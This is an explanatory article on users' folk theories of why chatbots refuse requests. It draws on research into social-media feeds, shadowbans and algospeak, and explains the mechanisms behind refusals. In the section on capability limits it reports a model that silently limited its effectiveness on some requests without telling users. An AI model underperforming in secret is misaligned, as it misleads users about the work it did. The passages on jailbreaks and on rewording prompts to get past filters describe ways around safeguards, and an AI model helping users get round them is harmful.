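# Folk theories of language model constraints and their effect on jailbreaking and capability elicitation

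## What a folk theory is, and how a chatbot's limits really work

Large language models are programs that produce text one small piece at a time by predicting what should come next. Companies build chatbots around them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and limit what the chatbots will write. Some limits come from training, and others come from instructions the user never sees or from separate software that checks messages on their way in and out. All of these limits are constraints, and a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request is a refusal. Users see the refusals but little of what causes them, so they come up with their own explanations. They might think that a certain word sets off an alarm, that the company fears lawsuits, or that the model could answer anything if someone switched off the filter.

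Such an explanation is a folk theory. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes folk theories as informal, often half-conscious accounts that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to act towards it. A folk theory may be right, but it matters because people act on it. Someone who thinks a banned word caused a refusal will swap the word, while someone who blames the company's lawyers may give up or feel entitled to trick the system. A professional tester who thinks the refusal shows ignorance may record that the model lacks the skill.

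A mental model is narrower than a folk theory and more demanding. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) requires that its holder can predict how the system will respond when the input changes in a given way. A person can have a good mental model of a fridge's controls without understanding refrigeration. People fall back on folk theories when a system seems too complicated for a mental model, and folk theories cover more, including guesses about the builders' motives. The guess that the company fears lawsuits may be true, but it doesn't help a user predict whether "stabbed" will get through where "gutted" did not.

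People can form a good mental model of a complex system. In an experiment with 1,250 people and 25 ways of ranking a social media feed, Popowski and colleagues found that people could predict even a language model's rankings if the model followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as they would. When either condition failed, their predictions were only slightly better than guessing. A chatbot's limits would probably not meet both conditions, because what the user experiences as one rule is the combined effect of several mechanisms that different people control.

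Lin uses "folk" to describe a kind of explanation, not the sophistication of the person who holds it, and researchers and policymakers hold folk theories alongside their technical knowledge. Of the six misconceptions Lin describes, the one directly about constraints is the belief that safety training is a removable filter over a neutral core. Lin argues more convincingly that this belief is mistaken than that it is widespread, since it did not appear in the AI policies from publishers and psychology associations that Lin examined for misconceptions.

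### The layers behind a reply

The developer, the company that makes the model, first trains it on a vast body of text, then on sample conversations and human judgments of its replies. During this later training, the model learns to decline some requests. According to Lin, this changes the same weights (the numbers inside the model) that hold its knowledge and skills, so there is no unchanged model underneath. Outsiders could examine the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 because its weights are public. Some of its political censorship was in the weights, and some was in filters on the official app's servers, which interrupted or overwrote answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Independent groups then retrained or edited the weights and reported fewer political refusals with little loss of ability. The filter theory is therefore partly right, because learned refusals can be edited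 to some extent, but the editing changed the model itself.

Users see only the results of this training, which do not always look like refusals. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed its rules in September 2025 to favour "safe completion", in which the model gives what help it safely can. A trained limit can therefore look like a vague answer. Learned refusals are also tendencies that change from one model to the next. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, Astra, refused 91.5%.

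Some developers publish the rules they train their models to follow. OpenAI's rules are in a long public document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safe completion. Instructions have five levels of authority, which from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, apply whatever anyone asks. Defaults can change on request, so a user who asks for a roast should normally get one despite a general policy against abuse. Both examples come from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which also explains why the Spec does not fully predict the model's behaviour. The Spec usually aims up to three months ahead of current behaviour, training misses cases or teaches the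 wrong lesson, and the text covers the model rather than the whole product. The Spec therefore shows what OpenAI intends, but a given reply may not match it, and one hesitant answer does not reveal whether a hard rule or a default lay behind it.

The model receives a system prompt before the user's message. This prompt contains instructions from the developer or an operator (a business that runs its own product on the model). A bank, for example, can restrict its assistant to discussing banking. The user usually cannot see this prompt, and its effects look like the model's own character. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating its system prompt. A user who noticed the change could not have told from the conversation whether it came from the prompt or the weights.

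Safeguard classifiers are separate, smaller models that check requests and replies and can block either. The developer sets how they are tuned, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how Anthropic did this for its model Claude Fable 5. The company tuned the cybersecurity classifiers to fire on requests it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would slip by. Anthropic calls this zone the safety margin and made it much larger than for any earlier launch. It expects users to think the model is refusing reasonable requests, when a classifier is actually blocking them.

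How much of a block the user can see depends on the product. In Claude's own apps, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a notice appears, a model from the company's Opus line usually takes over, and a label names the model that answered. But the checks also cover memory, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Programmers building on the model get a category with the refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories, including a catch-all for "general harms", and warns under four of them that legitimate work can trigger the block. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, distinguish classifier blocks from the model's own refusals, yet both reach the programmer with the same status, "refusal". The app's builder then decides what the user learns. On Amazon's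 cloud platform Bedrock, customers may get a stock sentence about content filters or a refusal from the model, and AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* covers both together.

Routing, the automatic choice of which model answers, is a less obvious limit on replies. OpenAI has moved conversations that show signs of acute distress to a different model, a practice people argued over in 2025, and ChatGPT names the active model only when a user asks. From March 2026, paying users who hit their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking got a smaller model that the menu did not list. In Anthropic's programming interface, after a classifier diverts one message, later messages in that conversation can go straight to the substitute model for about an hour. Those later replies lack the usual marker of a switch because no model declined the messages. To users, these switches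 look like a change of tone or a drop in quality.

A chatbot's limits also depend on the user's account. OpenAI estimates whether a ChatGPT user on a consumer plan is under 18 and applies teen safeguards accordingly, the technology news site TechRound reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tighter limits on graphic violence and other subjects for users known or predicted to be under 18. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more when a user is flagged as high-risk, and runs a safeguard called "safety context" that combines warning signs from several conversations. Two people can therefore type the same sentence and get different treatment without being able to see the difference.

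Other limits are inabilities that nobody sets. A model cannot use a chapter that has dropped out of its context window, the limited amount of text it can work from at once, and it cannot look up today's news without a search tool. Inability shows up as a mistake, a thin answer, or the words "I can't", which often appear in refusals too.

### Why the same request can get two answers

The reply can vary even when every layer is fixed. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), a decoding procedure picks one, and the cycle repeats. Lin distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the particular samples a user sees. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the procedure almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks less likely ones more often. Since each token depends on the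 earlier ones, a small difference in the opening words can determine whether the model refuses a request or completes it.

Suppose a model refuses some request with probability 0.6 (an invented figure). Two people who each ask once, in fresh conversations, get different outcomes with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Someone who asks three times gets at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.6³, about 0.78. If that person changed a word before the attempt that worked, the change will seem to have caused the model to answer.

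The calculation holds only if the tries are independent. Within a single conversation they are not, because the model also reads its earlier refusal. Classifiers behave differently. Bricken and colleagues warn programmers that resending the same request after a block just produces another block, because the offending text is still in the history.

### A novelist gets a refusal

A novelist uses a writing app that runs on a commercial model. She attaches the manuscript of her thriller and asks for the scene in which the villain beats a courier to death. The assistant replies that it can't help with it. She has published violent books for years and finds the refusal faintly insulting.

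The model may have refused by chance, and might have answered the same request a minute later. An update may also have changed how it handles gore, which developers test for. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), gore was one of only two categories where GPT-5.6 Sol's score differed measurably from its predecessor's. Or the app's operator may sell mainly to schools and have written a system prompt to suit them.

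It is also possible that her message never reached the model. Skill Struck, which offers a chat service for schools, passes messages through OpenAI's moderation software before they go to Claude. The company tells teachers in its *FAQ* that this software flags messages that could lead to violent or graphic content, such as horror, death and monsters, and that the same message passes if they try it in Claude directly. A pupil who blamed Anthropic for that refusal would be mistaken, because OpenAI's software flagged the message.

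Something else in the manuscript could be causing the refusal. If chapter nine has a plausible account of a break-in to a power station's network, a cybersecurity classifier may fire on the file regardless of the beating. The developer's software may also have misclassified her as a teenager. Or the chapter that introduces the courier may have dropped out of the context window, in which case the chatbot's "can't" is literally true.

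| Cause | Who decided | If she tries again |
|---|---|---|
| Learned refusal | The model's developer | A fresh conversation may produce the scene |
| System prompt | The app's operator | This app will tend to decline; another on the same model may not |
| Filter ahead of the model | The operator, perhaps with another firm's software | The same wording will usually fail here and may pass elsewhere |
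| Classifier fires on the manuscript | The model's developer | The result depends on the file more than on her message |
| Age estimate | The developer's software | Another adult's account may get the scene with the same words |
| Missing chapter | Nobody | The scene arrives once she pastes the chapter in |

A mental model would let her fill in the right-hand column, but a single exchange does not. Every cause in the table is about equally likely to produce the same sentence, so seeing it gives her little reason to favour one cause over another. Her beliefs barely change, and if she already thought AI companies were prudish, she can now take the reply as an example. An app that shows a notice when a classifier fires, or names the model that answered, would let her rule out some of the causes, though with a notice she would still have to guess which passage triggered the classifier.

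### Unwilling, unable, and jailbroken

If the chapter was missing, the model was unable to continue. In the other cases, the model could have written the scene but did not. People usually call such a model "unwilling", without claiming anything about its wishes. Capability means what a model can do under favourable conditions, not what it usually does. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so anyone who judged the model's skill from Fable's refusals would be wrong.

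Policy limits and capability limits can also mix. When Fable 5's biology classifier is triggered, Anthropic passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so the user gets a weaker answer because of a policy decision. Anthropic at first went further with requests about building frontier language models. The software developer Simon Willison reported in June 2026 that Fable would "limit effectiveness" on these without notifying the user. After an outcry, the company made the safeguard visible. While the original policy stood, users could not have told from a weak answer whether Fable was restricted or unable to do better. Professional evaluators can tell the difference by testing a version without refusal training, but the public has no such version of Fable.

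Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability, through better prompts, tools, extra training or more time. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, an older model connected to genomics databases, which scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound, even after trying several elicitation methods at the highest reasoning effort, because further prompting or fine-tuning could bring out more.

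A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce output that its constraints are supposed to prevent, but developers define the term differently. OpenAI defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts that get around the model's refusal training, and tests them with the production classifiers switched off. Anthropic counts techniques that bypass any of a model's safeguards. A prompt that gets past refusal training but is blocked by a classifier could therefore succeed in OpenAI's test but fail in its product.

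Whether rewording a prompt counts as jailbreaking also depends on the user's purpose. Skill Struck itself advises teachers to reword flagged prompts and add the educational context. A novelist who does the same after a filter flags her murder scene by mistake is not jailbreaking, but someone who passes off a real plan as fiction is, even though their opening messages might be identical.

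## What users of feeds and recommenders believe about the algorithm

Researchers studied folk theories of software, mostly social media, for years before chatbots became common. A feed is the stream of posts a user sees when opening Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. The company's software chooses and orders the posts, and a recommender does the same for songs or videos. Like the novelist whose request was refused, the user of a feed sees a result and has to guess its cause. The user of a feed is worse off in one respect, because nothing shows her that the software left a post out.

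### Noticing that there is a filter

*A path to understanding the effects of algorithm awareness* (Hamilton, Karahalios and colleagues, 2014) described an informal survey of Facebook users, which found that almost none of them knew that Facebook filtered anything. A prize-winning professor of medicine asked, "Why in the world would they do that?"

A year later, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, put the question to 40 Facebook users around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to resemble the US population in gender, age, race and income. To avoid asking directly about an algorithm, they described an imaginary friend, Sarah, who posts a public story, and asked whether it would appear in the participant's feed. Twenty-five people (62.5%) did not know that Facebook hid stories. When they missed a story, they thought they had scrolled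 too fast or visited too rarely.

The researchers then showed participants their own data through a tool called FeedVis. One column listed everything their friends had posted in the past week or less, and a second listed only what Facebook had shown. Several people discovered that they had attributed missing posts to their friends when Facebook had filtered them out. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted, and a few thought a friend had left Facebook. Others had taken a friend's silence as a sign that the two of them weren't close.

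Of the 15 who already knew about the filter, 12 had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others. Seven had reasoned that hundreds of friends must produce more posts than anyone could read, so something had to be selecting which ones appeared. Only three had heard about it from other people or the news. The aware group opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for the rest. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. Awareness did not vary noticeably with years of membership or the share of posts that Facebook hid.

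Eslami and colleagues conclude that people learn about an algorithm by actively engaging with it, and that seeing its output is not enough. The page managers fit this conclusion well. Everyone in the aware group had also used Facebook's settings to adjust the feed, but this is weaker evidence, because people who know about a filter have more reason to look for the controls. The study does not establish whether the awareness or the use of the settings came first.

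The 62.5% figure comes from 40 people, so it doesn't give a rate for the public. MediaShift's *New Research Shows Students Are Largely Unaware of News Personalization* (2017) reports a similar result from a survey of 147 college students. Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works* reports that around half of US adults on Facebook said they did not understand why some posts appeared and others didn't. But a person can know that a feed is filtered without understanding how. The wording of a question can also affect the answers. A 2015 survey by Rader and Gray asked people outright whether they believed the feed showed them every post, which could itself make them suspect that it didn't.

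### Ten theories from forty people

While participants looked through FeedVis, they tried to work out what rule could have produced the two columns. The team published those explanations in a second paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), which lists ten folk theories. The two founding studies therefore seem to draw on the same 40 people. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* illustrates the theories with quotations from the interviews.

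| Theory | What the person believed |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see |
| Global popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | Text, photos and videos differ in reach |
| Narcissus | You see more from people who are like you |
| Original content | A photo you upload travels further than one you share from another page |
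| Control panel | Hiding things changes what appears later |
| Loud and quiet friends | People who post constantly crowd out the others |
| Fresh blood | New friends get extra prominence |
| Randomness | Facebook picks some fraction of each friend's posts by chance |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is powerful and perceptive, and nobody can know how it works |

Several of these theories were probably true at once. According to Eslami and colleagues, Facebook at the time used close to 100,000 factors, so a user could be right about one of them and still predict badly. Some theories were also more detailed than anyone could have checked. One participant was sure that Facebook cut a written post's reach as soon as the writer attached a picture.

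FeedVis showed what the filter had done to a particular feed without revealing the rule. The researchers call these visible hints "seams". *First I “like” it, then I hide it* reports that people given these hints could quickly develop theories and made plans that depended on them. Seeing the unfiltered feed also led to theories more favourable to Facebook. According to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios* (2017), notes on a talk by one of the researchers, some people concluded that the company was wisely removing dull material. The blogger warns that the notes are unreliable, but the 2015 paper has a similar result. More than half the participants came to appreciate the filter during the session, often after seeing how many of the hidden posts were birthday wishes between other people. They disagreed with Facebook much more about whom they wanted to hear from than about which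 posts they wanted to read. When the researchers let them make changes, they moved 43% of their friends to a different level of visibility but only 17% of the individual posts.

Every participant saw the hints, so the study can't separate the effect of the hints from the effect of spending one to three hours discussing Facebook with a researcher. The hints made theories easier to form, but those theories weren't necessarily correct.

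Participants could not always use their theories. When the researchers asked how they would change their feeds, people drew on only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and control panel, both of which concern things a user can do. Eight people could not think of any way to make the changes. One of them, asked how she would get her cousin's story to appear, answered, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

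A false theory can still be useful. In a 1986 study of home thermostats, described in Quartz, Willett Kempton found that some people thought of the dial as a valve, with more heat flowing the further they turned it. Others correctly thought of it as a switch that turned the heating on and off to hold a temperature. In some cases the people with the valve theory used less energy. Kempton argued that the theory an engineer needs to design a thermostat may not be the best one for using one at home.

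### Theories with and without a mechanism

The ten theories came from people who were looking at their own data in a laboratory. Most people's everyday ideas about an algorithm are much vaguer. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon replace its chronological timeline with one sorted by relevance. Users responded under the hashtag #RIPTwitter, and for *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the following five days. They classified 10,050 by hand and trained software to classify the rest.

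Only 23% of the hand-coded tweets contained any theory of what the algorithm would do. DeVito and colleagues divide these theories into two kinds. An operational theory includes something the algorithm would use to choose posts, such as popularity, relevance to the user or the company's own priorities. An abstract theory is a belief that the algorithm will change things, with no explanation of how. Examples include "Algorithms ruin everything" and the complaint that Twitter would turn into Facebook. About 69% of the theories were abstract.

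The two kinds of theory went with different complaints. People who were simply angry tended to have the vaguest theories, while people who named a particular use of Twitter they stood to lose, such as following a match live, held operational theories more often than chance would predict. DeVito and colleagues suggest that a more detailed theory may let people object in more detail, and so more usefully. The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the collection implies, because the coders read the theory and the complaint from the same short tweet. A user who calls the change a cash grab, for example, is complaining and also more or less stating a theory about the company's priorities. The researchers also say the rumour was false, so users were theorising about a change none of them had seen.

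DeVito and colleagues deliberately count abstract theories as folk theories, although a stricter definition would require a claim about causes. They note that under the stricter definition, earlier work such as Rader and Gray's had mainly found theories about mechanisms, like a platform's attempt to show relevant or popular posts. Their wider definition includes attitudes and expectations because those also determine how people react.

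French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, used metaphors to study attitudes. They collected people's metaphors for Facebook's feed and for Twitter in a survey of 3,375 people, grouped them statistically in a second survey of 1,547, and repeated the grouping with 1,597 more. This produced four theories, in which the system is a rational assistant, a transparent platform, a corporate black box or an unwanted observer. These theories describe what sort of thing people think they are dealing with, and two of the four clearly reflect suspicion, but none would help anyone predict whether a post will reach a particular person. The samples were far larger than those in the interview studies, which makes it hard to dismiss the theories as the quirks of a few participants.

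### Sources, and what happens when the platform changes

To learn where people get these ideas, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 at a Midwestern university for *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*. They wrote each factor a participant mentioned on a card and asked the participant to arrange the cards into a model of how the platform chose an audience for a post. They then handed over cards with factors from earlier studies and observed whether and how the participant changed the model.

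About 89% of participants based their beliefs about the algorithm on the platform itself, by noticing patterns in the feed or seeing what happened after they liked something. One reasoned that if Facebook has a button for hiding a certain kind of content, then content must affect the ranking. Half combined such observations with outside sources, mainly friends, partners and the press. Everyone who relied only on the platform had above-average internet skills, while everyone who relied mainly on other people had below-average skills.

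Combining sources was sometimes good practice, but agreement between people who are all guessing can feel like confirmation. One participant had a hunch that likes and comments drove the Facebook feed, and began to act on it when a boyfriend said the same. He had read it in a Reddit post, and she had no way of knowing whether the post's writer knew any more than she did.

DeVito and colleagues judged 61% of the theories to be malleable and 29% rigid, and could not judge the rest. One participant with a malleable theory, who claimed to understand 10 to 20% of Facebook's feed, tripled the number of factors in their model after seeing the new cards. People with rigid theories tended to have built them from their own observations of the platform, with little input from others. One of them rejected every new card and repeatedly said they trusted what they had seen. With 28 participants from one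 university, the percentages mean little, but the pattern suggests that personal experience with a system can make people surer without making them more accurate.

Even an accurate theory can go out of date. DeVito (2021) followed 25 LGBTQ+ users for seven weeks in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*. The paper opens with an imagined user who is out to her friends but not to her family. She believes that Facebook distributes posts according to their meaning, so she fills her queer posts with keywords that would never interest her relatives. This works for a month, until Facebook changes something without telling her and her theory starts to mislead her.

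DeVito counts any difference that users perceive and think relevant as a change, whether or not the company altered anything. This is the right definition for studying behaviour, because people also revise their theories after imagined changes. Their revisions depended on how sophisticated their theorising already was and on what DeVito calls the perceived spirit of the platform, roughly what they think it is for and whose interests it serves. If two people notice the same drop in likes, the one who distrusts the company is more likely to read it as hostile.

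### Music and short videos

For *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify* (2020), Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues interviewed 30 users in Costa Rica, ran focus groups with 22 more, and had people draw how they thought the recommendations worked. The two main theories were that Spotify was like a person who watches users closely and makes suggestions based on what it learns, and that it was a machine full of resources that a listener could train. Some people held both. The second theory gives listeners a clear task, which is to train Spotify by playing the right songs.

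For *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (2021), Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues interviewed 15 American TikTok users about the app's main feed, the For You page. Participants believed that the algorithm suppressed content connected with marginalised groups, including people of colour, disabled people and LGBTQ+ people. The researchers named this the identity strainer theory. Interviews with users can show that people hold this belief and what they do about it, but cannot show whether TikTok's software behaved that way.

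### How people act on their theories

People acted on their theories of the feed long before anyone tested them. Some teenagers on Facebook believed that commercial words raised a post's rank, so they added product names to unrelated posts. Other users blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures. Eslami and colleagues, who recount both cases from earlier research, explain that the pictures appeared so often because many other people liked them. The mothers were posting no more than anyone would expect.

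In Eslami's study, the participants who knew about the filter were already trying to influence it. One avoided interacting with certain people so that their posts would gradually disappear. Others commented on their own posts to get them into more feeds. A participant quoted by Quartz liked things and then hid them to show approval without getting more of the same.

Two to six months after the sessions, 30 of the 40 participants answered a follow-up email, and 21 said they had begun to manipulate what they saw. Thirteen had used feed settings for the first time. Ten had changed how they dealt with friends, some giving fewer likes and others more. The paper reports that 83% changed their behaviour, but it also counts nine of the 30 as reporting no change, which would make it 70%. Both figures rely on what people told the researchers who had shown them the filter. Most were at least as satisfied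 with the feed as before, though one had quit Facebook because she felt lied to.

It is hard to judge whether any of this worked, because a feed's software learns from what people do. Someone who believes that liking a friend's photos brings more of them will like more photos, and will then see more of them if engagement counts at all. This confirms her theory, but she never finds out how much other factors mattered. One of the students DeVito and colleagues interviewed in 2018 decided that hashtags were the main thing driving distribution on Instagram. After adding more of them, the student reported getting more attention, and from the right people, and was satisfied with that result, though other things may have changed in the meantime.

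Users who suspect that software searches for forbidden words misspell them or use substitutes. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators about this coded language, known as algospeak. A creator may write "le$bean" for "lesbian" or say "unalive" for "kill". Creators who do this assume that the filter matches words and ignores context, and they guess which words are on its list. Viewers must still be able to understand the coded word and find the video. If the video does well, the creator will tend to credit the coded word. Creators rarely post a second version with the ordinary word for comparison, so the habit can survive even where no filter was looking for that word.

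### Suspected shadowbans

When moderators shadowban a user, they hide the user's posts from others without telling the user. They do this to people who would open a new account if they knew about the ban. Shadowbans lead to folk theories more readily than almost anything else a platform can do, because users can't tell a successful one from being ignored.

Reddit offers a rare chance to check users' suspicions of shadowbanning against fact. Its administrators use shadowbans often, and one community, /r/ShadowBan, lets through posts even from banned users. A bot replies to tell each user whether they are shadowbanned and which of their recent posts have been removed. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, treated each post there as a suspicion and counted 94,173 from 52,539 users over ten years. In 96.6%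 of cases, the user was not shadowbanned.

That number is uncertain because people can post there out of curiosity, and users who never heard of the community are missing. Reddit also hides individual posts without banning the person who wrote them. If a moderator hid a post and the user noticed it was missing and checked for a ban, that would count as a false suspicion, even though the user was right that someone had interfered and wrong only about how. Suchow and colleagues do not report how many of the 90,926 false suspicions were of this kind.

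They also asked 500 people who had posted there in 2021 what had made them suspect a shadowban. The most common reason, given by 16%, was that their posts got less of a response than they expected. Another 10.6% had a post removed, and 6.2% had a comment removed. Only 5.5% pointed to something controversial they had written. A few had been unable to chat or comment, and some people listed technical faults that a shadowban could not have caused.

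Suchow and colleagues describe the user's folk theory as a causal graph to explain how people infer a ban from silence. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. A controversial post makes a ban more likely, and a ban makes silence more likely. The user can see the post and the silence but not the ban, so she has to infer whether she was banned, and her conclusion depends heavily on how common she already thought bans were.

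When a post gets no response, how likely a user should think it is that she has been banned depends heavily on how common she already thought bans were. In an invented example, a ban always produces silence, and one in five posts by users who aren't banned also gets no response. A user who thinks that moderators ban 1% of people like her should respond to silence by putting the chance of a ban at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2), or about 5%. A user who thinks they ban 20% should put it at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 56%. Both users reason correctly from the same evidence, but they start from different beliefs about the platform, which may come from a friend, a news story or an earlier ban.

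In the model, a platform can reduce false suspicions by changing what it does, for instance by removing the shadowban tool. It can also change what users believe without changing the software, by publicly saying that it does or doesn't use shadowbans. Suchow and colleagues argue for the distinction but don't test whether such an announcement would work.

Cotter (2021), in *“Shadowbanning is not a thing”*, gives a reason to be wary of the second approach. She interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and studied online discussion of the platform's denials of shadowbanning. Influencers track their figures as part of their work, and many had seen their reach fall in ways they could not otherwise explain. Cotter calls the effect of the denials “black box gaslighting”. Because people assume that a company knows its own algorithm, a denial can make influencers doubt what they have observed and make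 their criticism look foolish to everyone else.

Her argument doesn't require every influencer to have been right, and the Reddit figures give good reason to think that many such suspicions are wrong. But a blanket denial rejects the sound suspicions along with the unsound ones. A company that hides single posts, or stops recommending them to strangers, can truthfully say it doesn't secretly ban accounts, leaving a user who noticed the drop in reach thinking she imagined it. The /r/ShadowBan bot does better because it checks a particular account and lists the posts that were removed.

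*Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* (Eslamimehdiabadi, 2019), a thesis by the lead researcher on the Facebook studies, tested different amounts of explanation for software that filters online reviews. More explanation helped people understand a decision, but it didn't change whether they agreed with it.

### What should carry over to chatbots

Chatbot users also infer hidden causes from what they can see. The invented shadowban figures apply to refusals with little adjustment, which is why a novelist who already thought AI companies prudish could see a refusal as one more example of this. Chatbot users probably also blame the wrong party. Facebook users blamed their friends for what Facebook had hidden, and a chatbot user can just as easily blame the model's developer for a filter that an app's operator installed. If people again prefer theories they can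 act on, theories about wording ought to be popular, since wording is the one thing every user controls.

The problem of awareness mostly goes away with chatbots, because a refusal appears on the screen and users don't need a tool like FeedVis to detect it. The problem returns when a limit is not announced, such as a switch to a weaker model. A user who notices only that the answers have got worse is in much the same position as a Redditor whose posts have stopped getting replies.

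Users can test a theory much more easily on a chatbot than on a feed. A person who posts a photo has to wait for other people to respond, and she can't post it ten times to check without annoying them. The University of Michigan's *Understanding and Designing for User Expectations of Algorithmic Media* describes people who suspect an algorithm is at work but can't verify it. A chatbot replies within seconds and without an audience, so someone could send one wording ten times in fresh conversations, change a word, send it ten more times and compare the replies. A fresh conversation also removes most of the feedback that muddles experiments on a feed, though memory features and account-level safeguards can bring some of it back. But people who stop at the first wording that works will often credit a change that had no effect, because replies can vary even when the wording stays the same. Quick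 replies could therefore produce more false theories as well as more true ones. The people with rigid theories in the 2018 interviews had relied on their own observations, which are easy to accumulate with a chatbot.

The feed studies are least useful for understanding what chatbots say about themselves. Facebook's feed never gave a reason for leaving out a post, so users had to look for one from friends, magazines and Reddit. A chatbot will explain a refusal if the user asks, but the explanation may be made up, even though it sounds as confident as everything else the chatbot writes.

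## What chatbot users believe about hidden rules, and where the beliefs come from

How people interpret a chatbot's refusal depends partly on how they think the chatbot works. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reports a poll in which 45% of people believed that an AI system looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. Only 28% picked the correct description, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. The figure was 27% among regular users, so regular use alone doesn't seem to correct the mistake.

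The poll asked only about answers, but each belief also suggests an explanation for refusals. If answers come from a database, the refused answer already exists and someone is withholding it. If the chatbot follows a script, the refusal is part of the script, and a different question might get a different scripted reply. Even people who correctly chose next-word prediction would have to guess at the rules, because it doesn't explain why a chatbot refuses some requests.

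Li, Kim and Lou (2026) held focus groups for *Into the black box* to learn how laypeople explain chatbots. Participants had theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, how it works, what it is like, and what users can expect of it. None of these areas is specifically about rules, which is typical of this research. Most of the evidence on what users believe about rules comes from studies of other topics, such as artists' complaints or posts about AI partners, and it is much stronger for some theories than for others.

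### How often users complain about the rules

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 137,154 posts that 89,346 people made on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT between December 2022 and November 2025, and used a language model to label them by topic. In January 2023, 5.9% of posts were about censorship or content policy restrictions. Of the topics with reported figures, only prompting and creative writing were more common that month. In November 2025 the share was 5.4%, and the downward trend over the whole period was not statistically significant. Complaints about getting direct or unfiltered answers went from 1.7% to 2.8%, also without a significant trend.

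Other early topics faded, with the share of posts that mentioned Google search falling from 2.0% to 0.6%, and the share that discussed how language models represent knowledge falling from 3.3% to 1.3%. People on the forum seem to have lost interest in how ChatGPT works, but they kept complaining about what it won't do.

These percentages reflect what people chose to post, and people are more likely to post a refusal than an ordinary answer. Reddit's users are also younger, whiter, more educated and more often male than the general public. And a post about censorship shows that its writer objects to a rule, but not necessarily what they think the rule is.

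### Five explanations of one refusal

The novelist whose chatbot wouldn't write a murder scene could explain it in at least five ways.

| Theory | What she would think happened |
|---|---|
| A filter over a freer model | The model could write the scene, but something on top of it blocked the text |
| Banned words | A word in her request is on a list |
| An agenda | The company is protecting its image or pushing its politics |
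| A verdict on the user | The system has her down as dangerous or depraved |
| A gagged speaker | The model would like to write the scene and isn't allowed to |

She could also hold several of these at once. Someone who blames a filter may think the company put it there for political reasons.

The best support for the filter theory comes from a study of artists. For *Generative AI in Creative Practice*, Shelby, Rismani and Rostamzadeh (2024) ran workshops with 15 artists from ten countries who used text-to-image models. Recruitment began in October 2022, just after OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to the public. Many of the artists thought that safety measures damaged the models as an artistic medium. One wanted to turn off every control so that "whatever is in the raw can actually come out". Another feared that the limits would leave artists with "stencils as opposed to pencils". A French artist,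 however, wanted more control but within guardrails that kept out pornography and spiders.

The fifteen artists chose to work with these tools, so they are not typical users, and they were mostly talking about what they wanted from a medium. But "the raw" implies an unrestricted model underneath, which was a fair description of some image generators at the time. Boykis (2022) looked into why the image generator Stable Diffusion would censor pictures of dolphins. Its safety filter ran only after the model had finished the picture. Someone who learned about AI limits from a tool like this had good reason to believe the filter theory. The theory would mislead them only when they applied it to a chatbot whose refusals come partly from its weights.

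Stable Diffusion's filter also shows how the banned-word theory can go wrong, because it checked the finished picture rather than the words of the request. Software turned the picture into a list of numbers that represented its content, then measured how similar this list was to 17 stored lists, each representing a sensitive concept. If the similarity to any of them passed a threshold, the filter blocked the picture. A user whose picture of dolphins was blocked could have removed the word "dolphin", got a picture through and concluded that the word was banned. Boykis's post includes the advice to adjust the prompt or try a different seed, the number that sets the random starting point. Either could help because it changes the picture.

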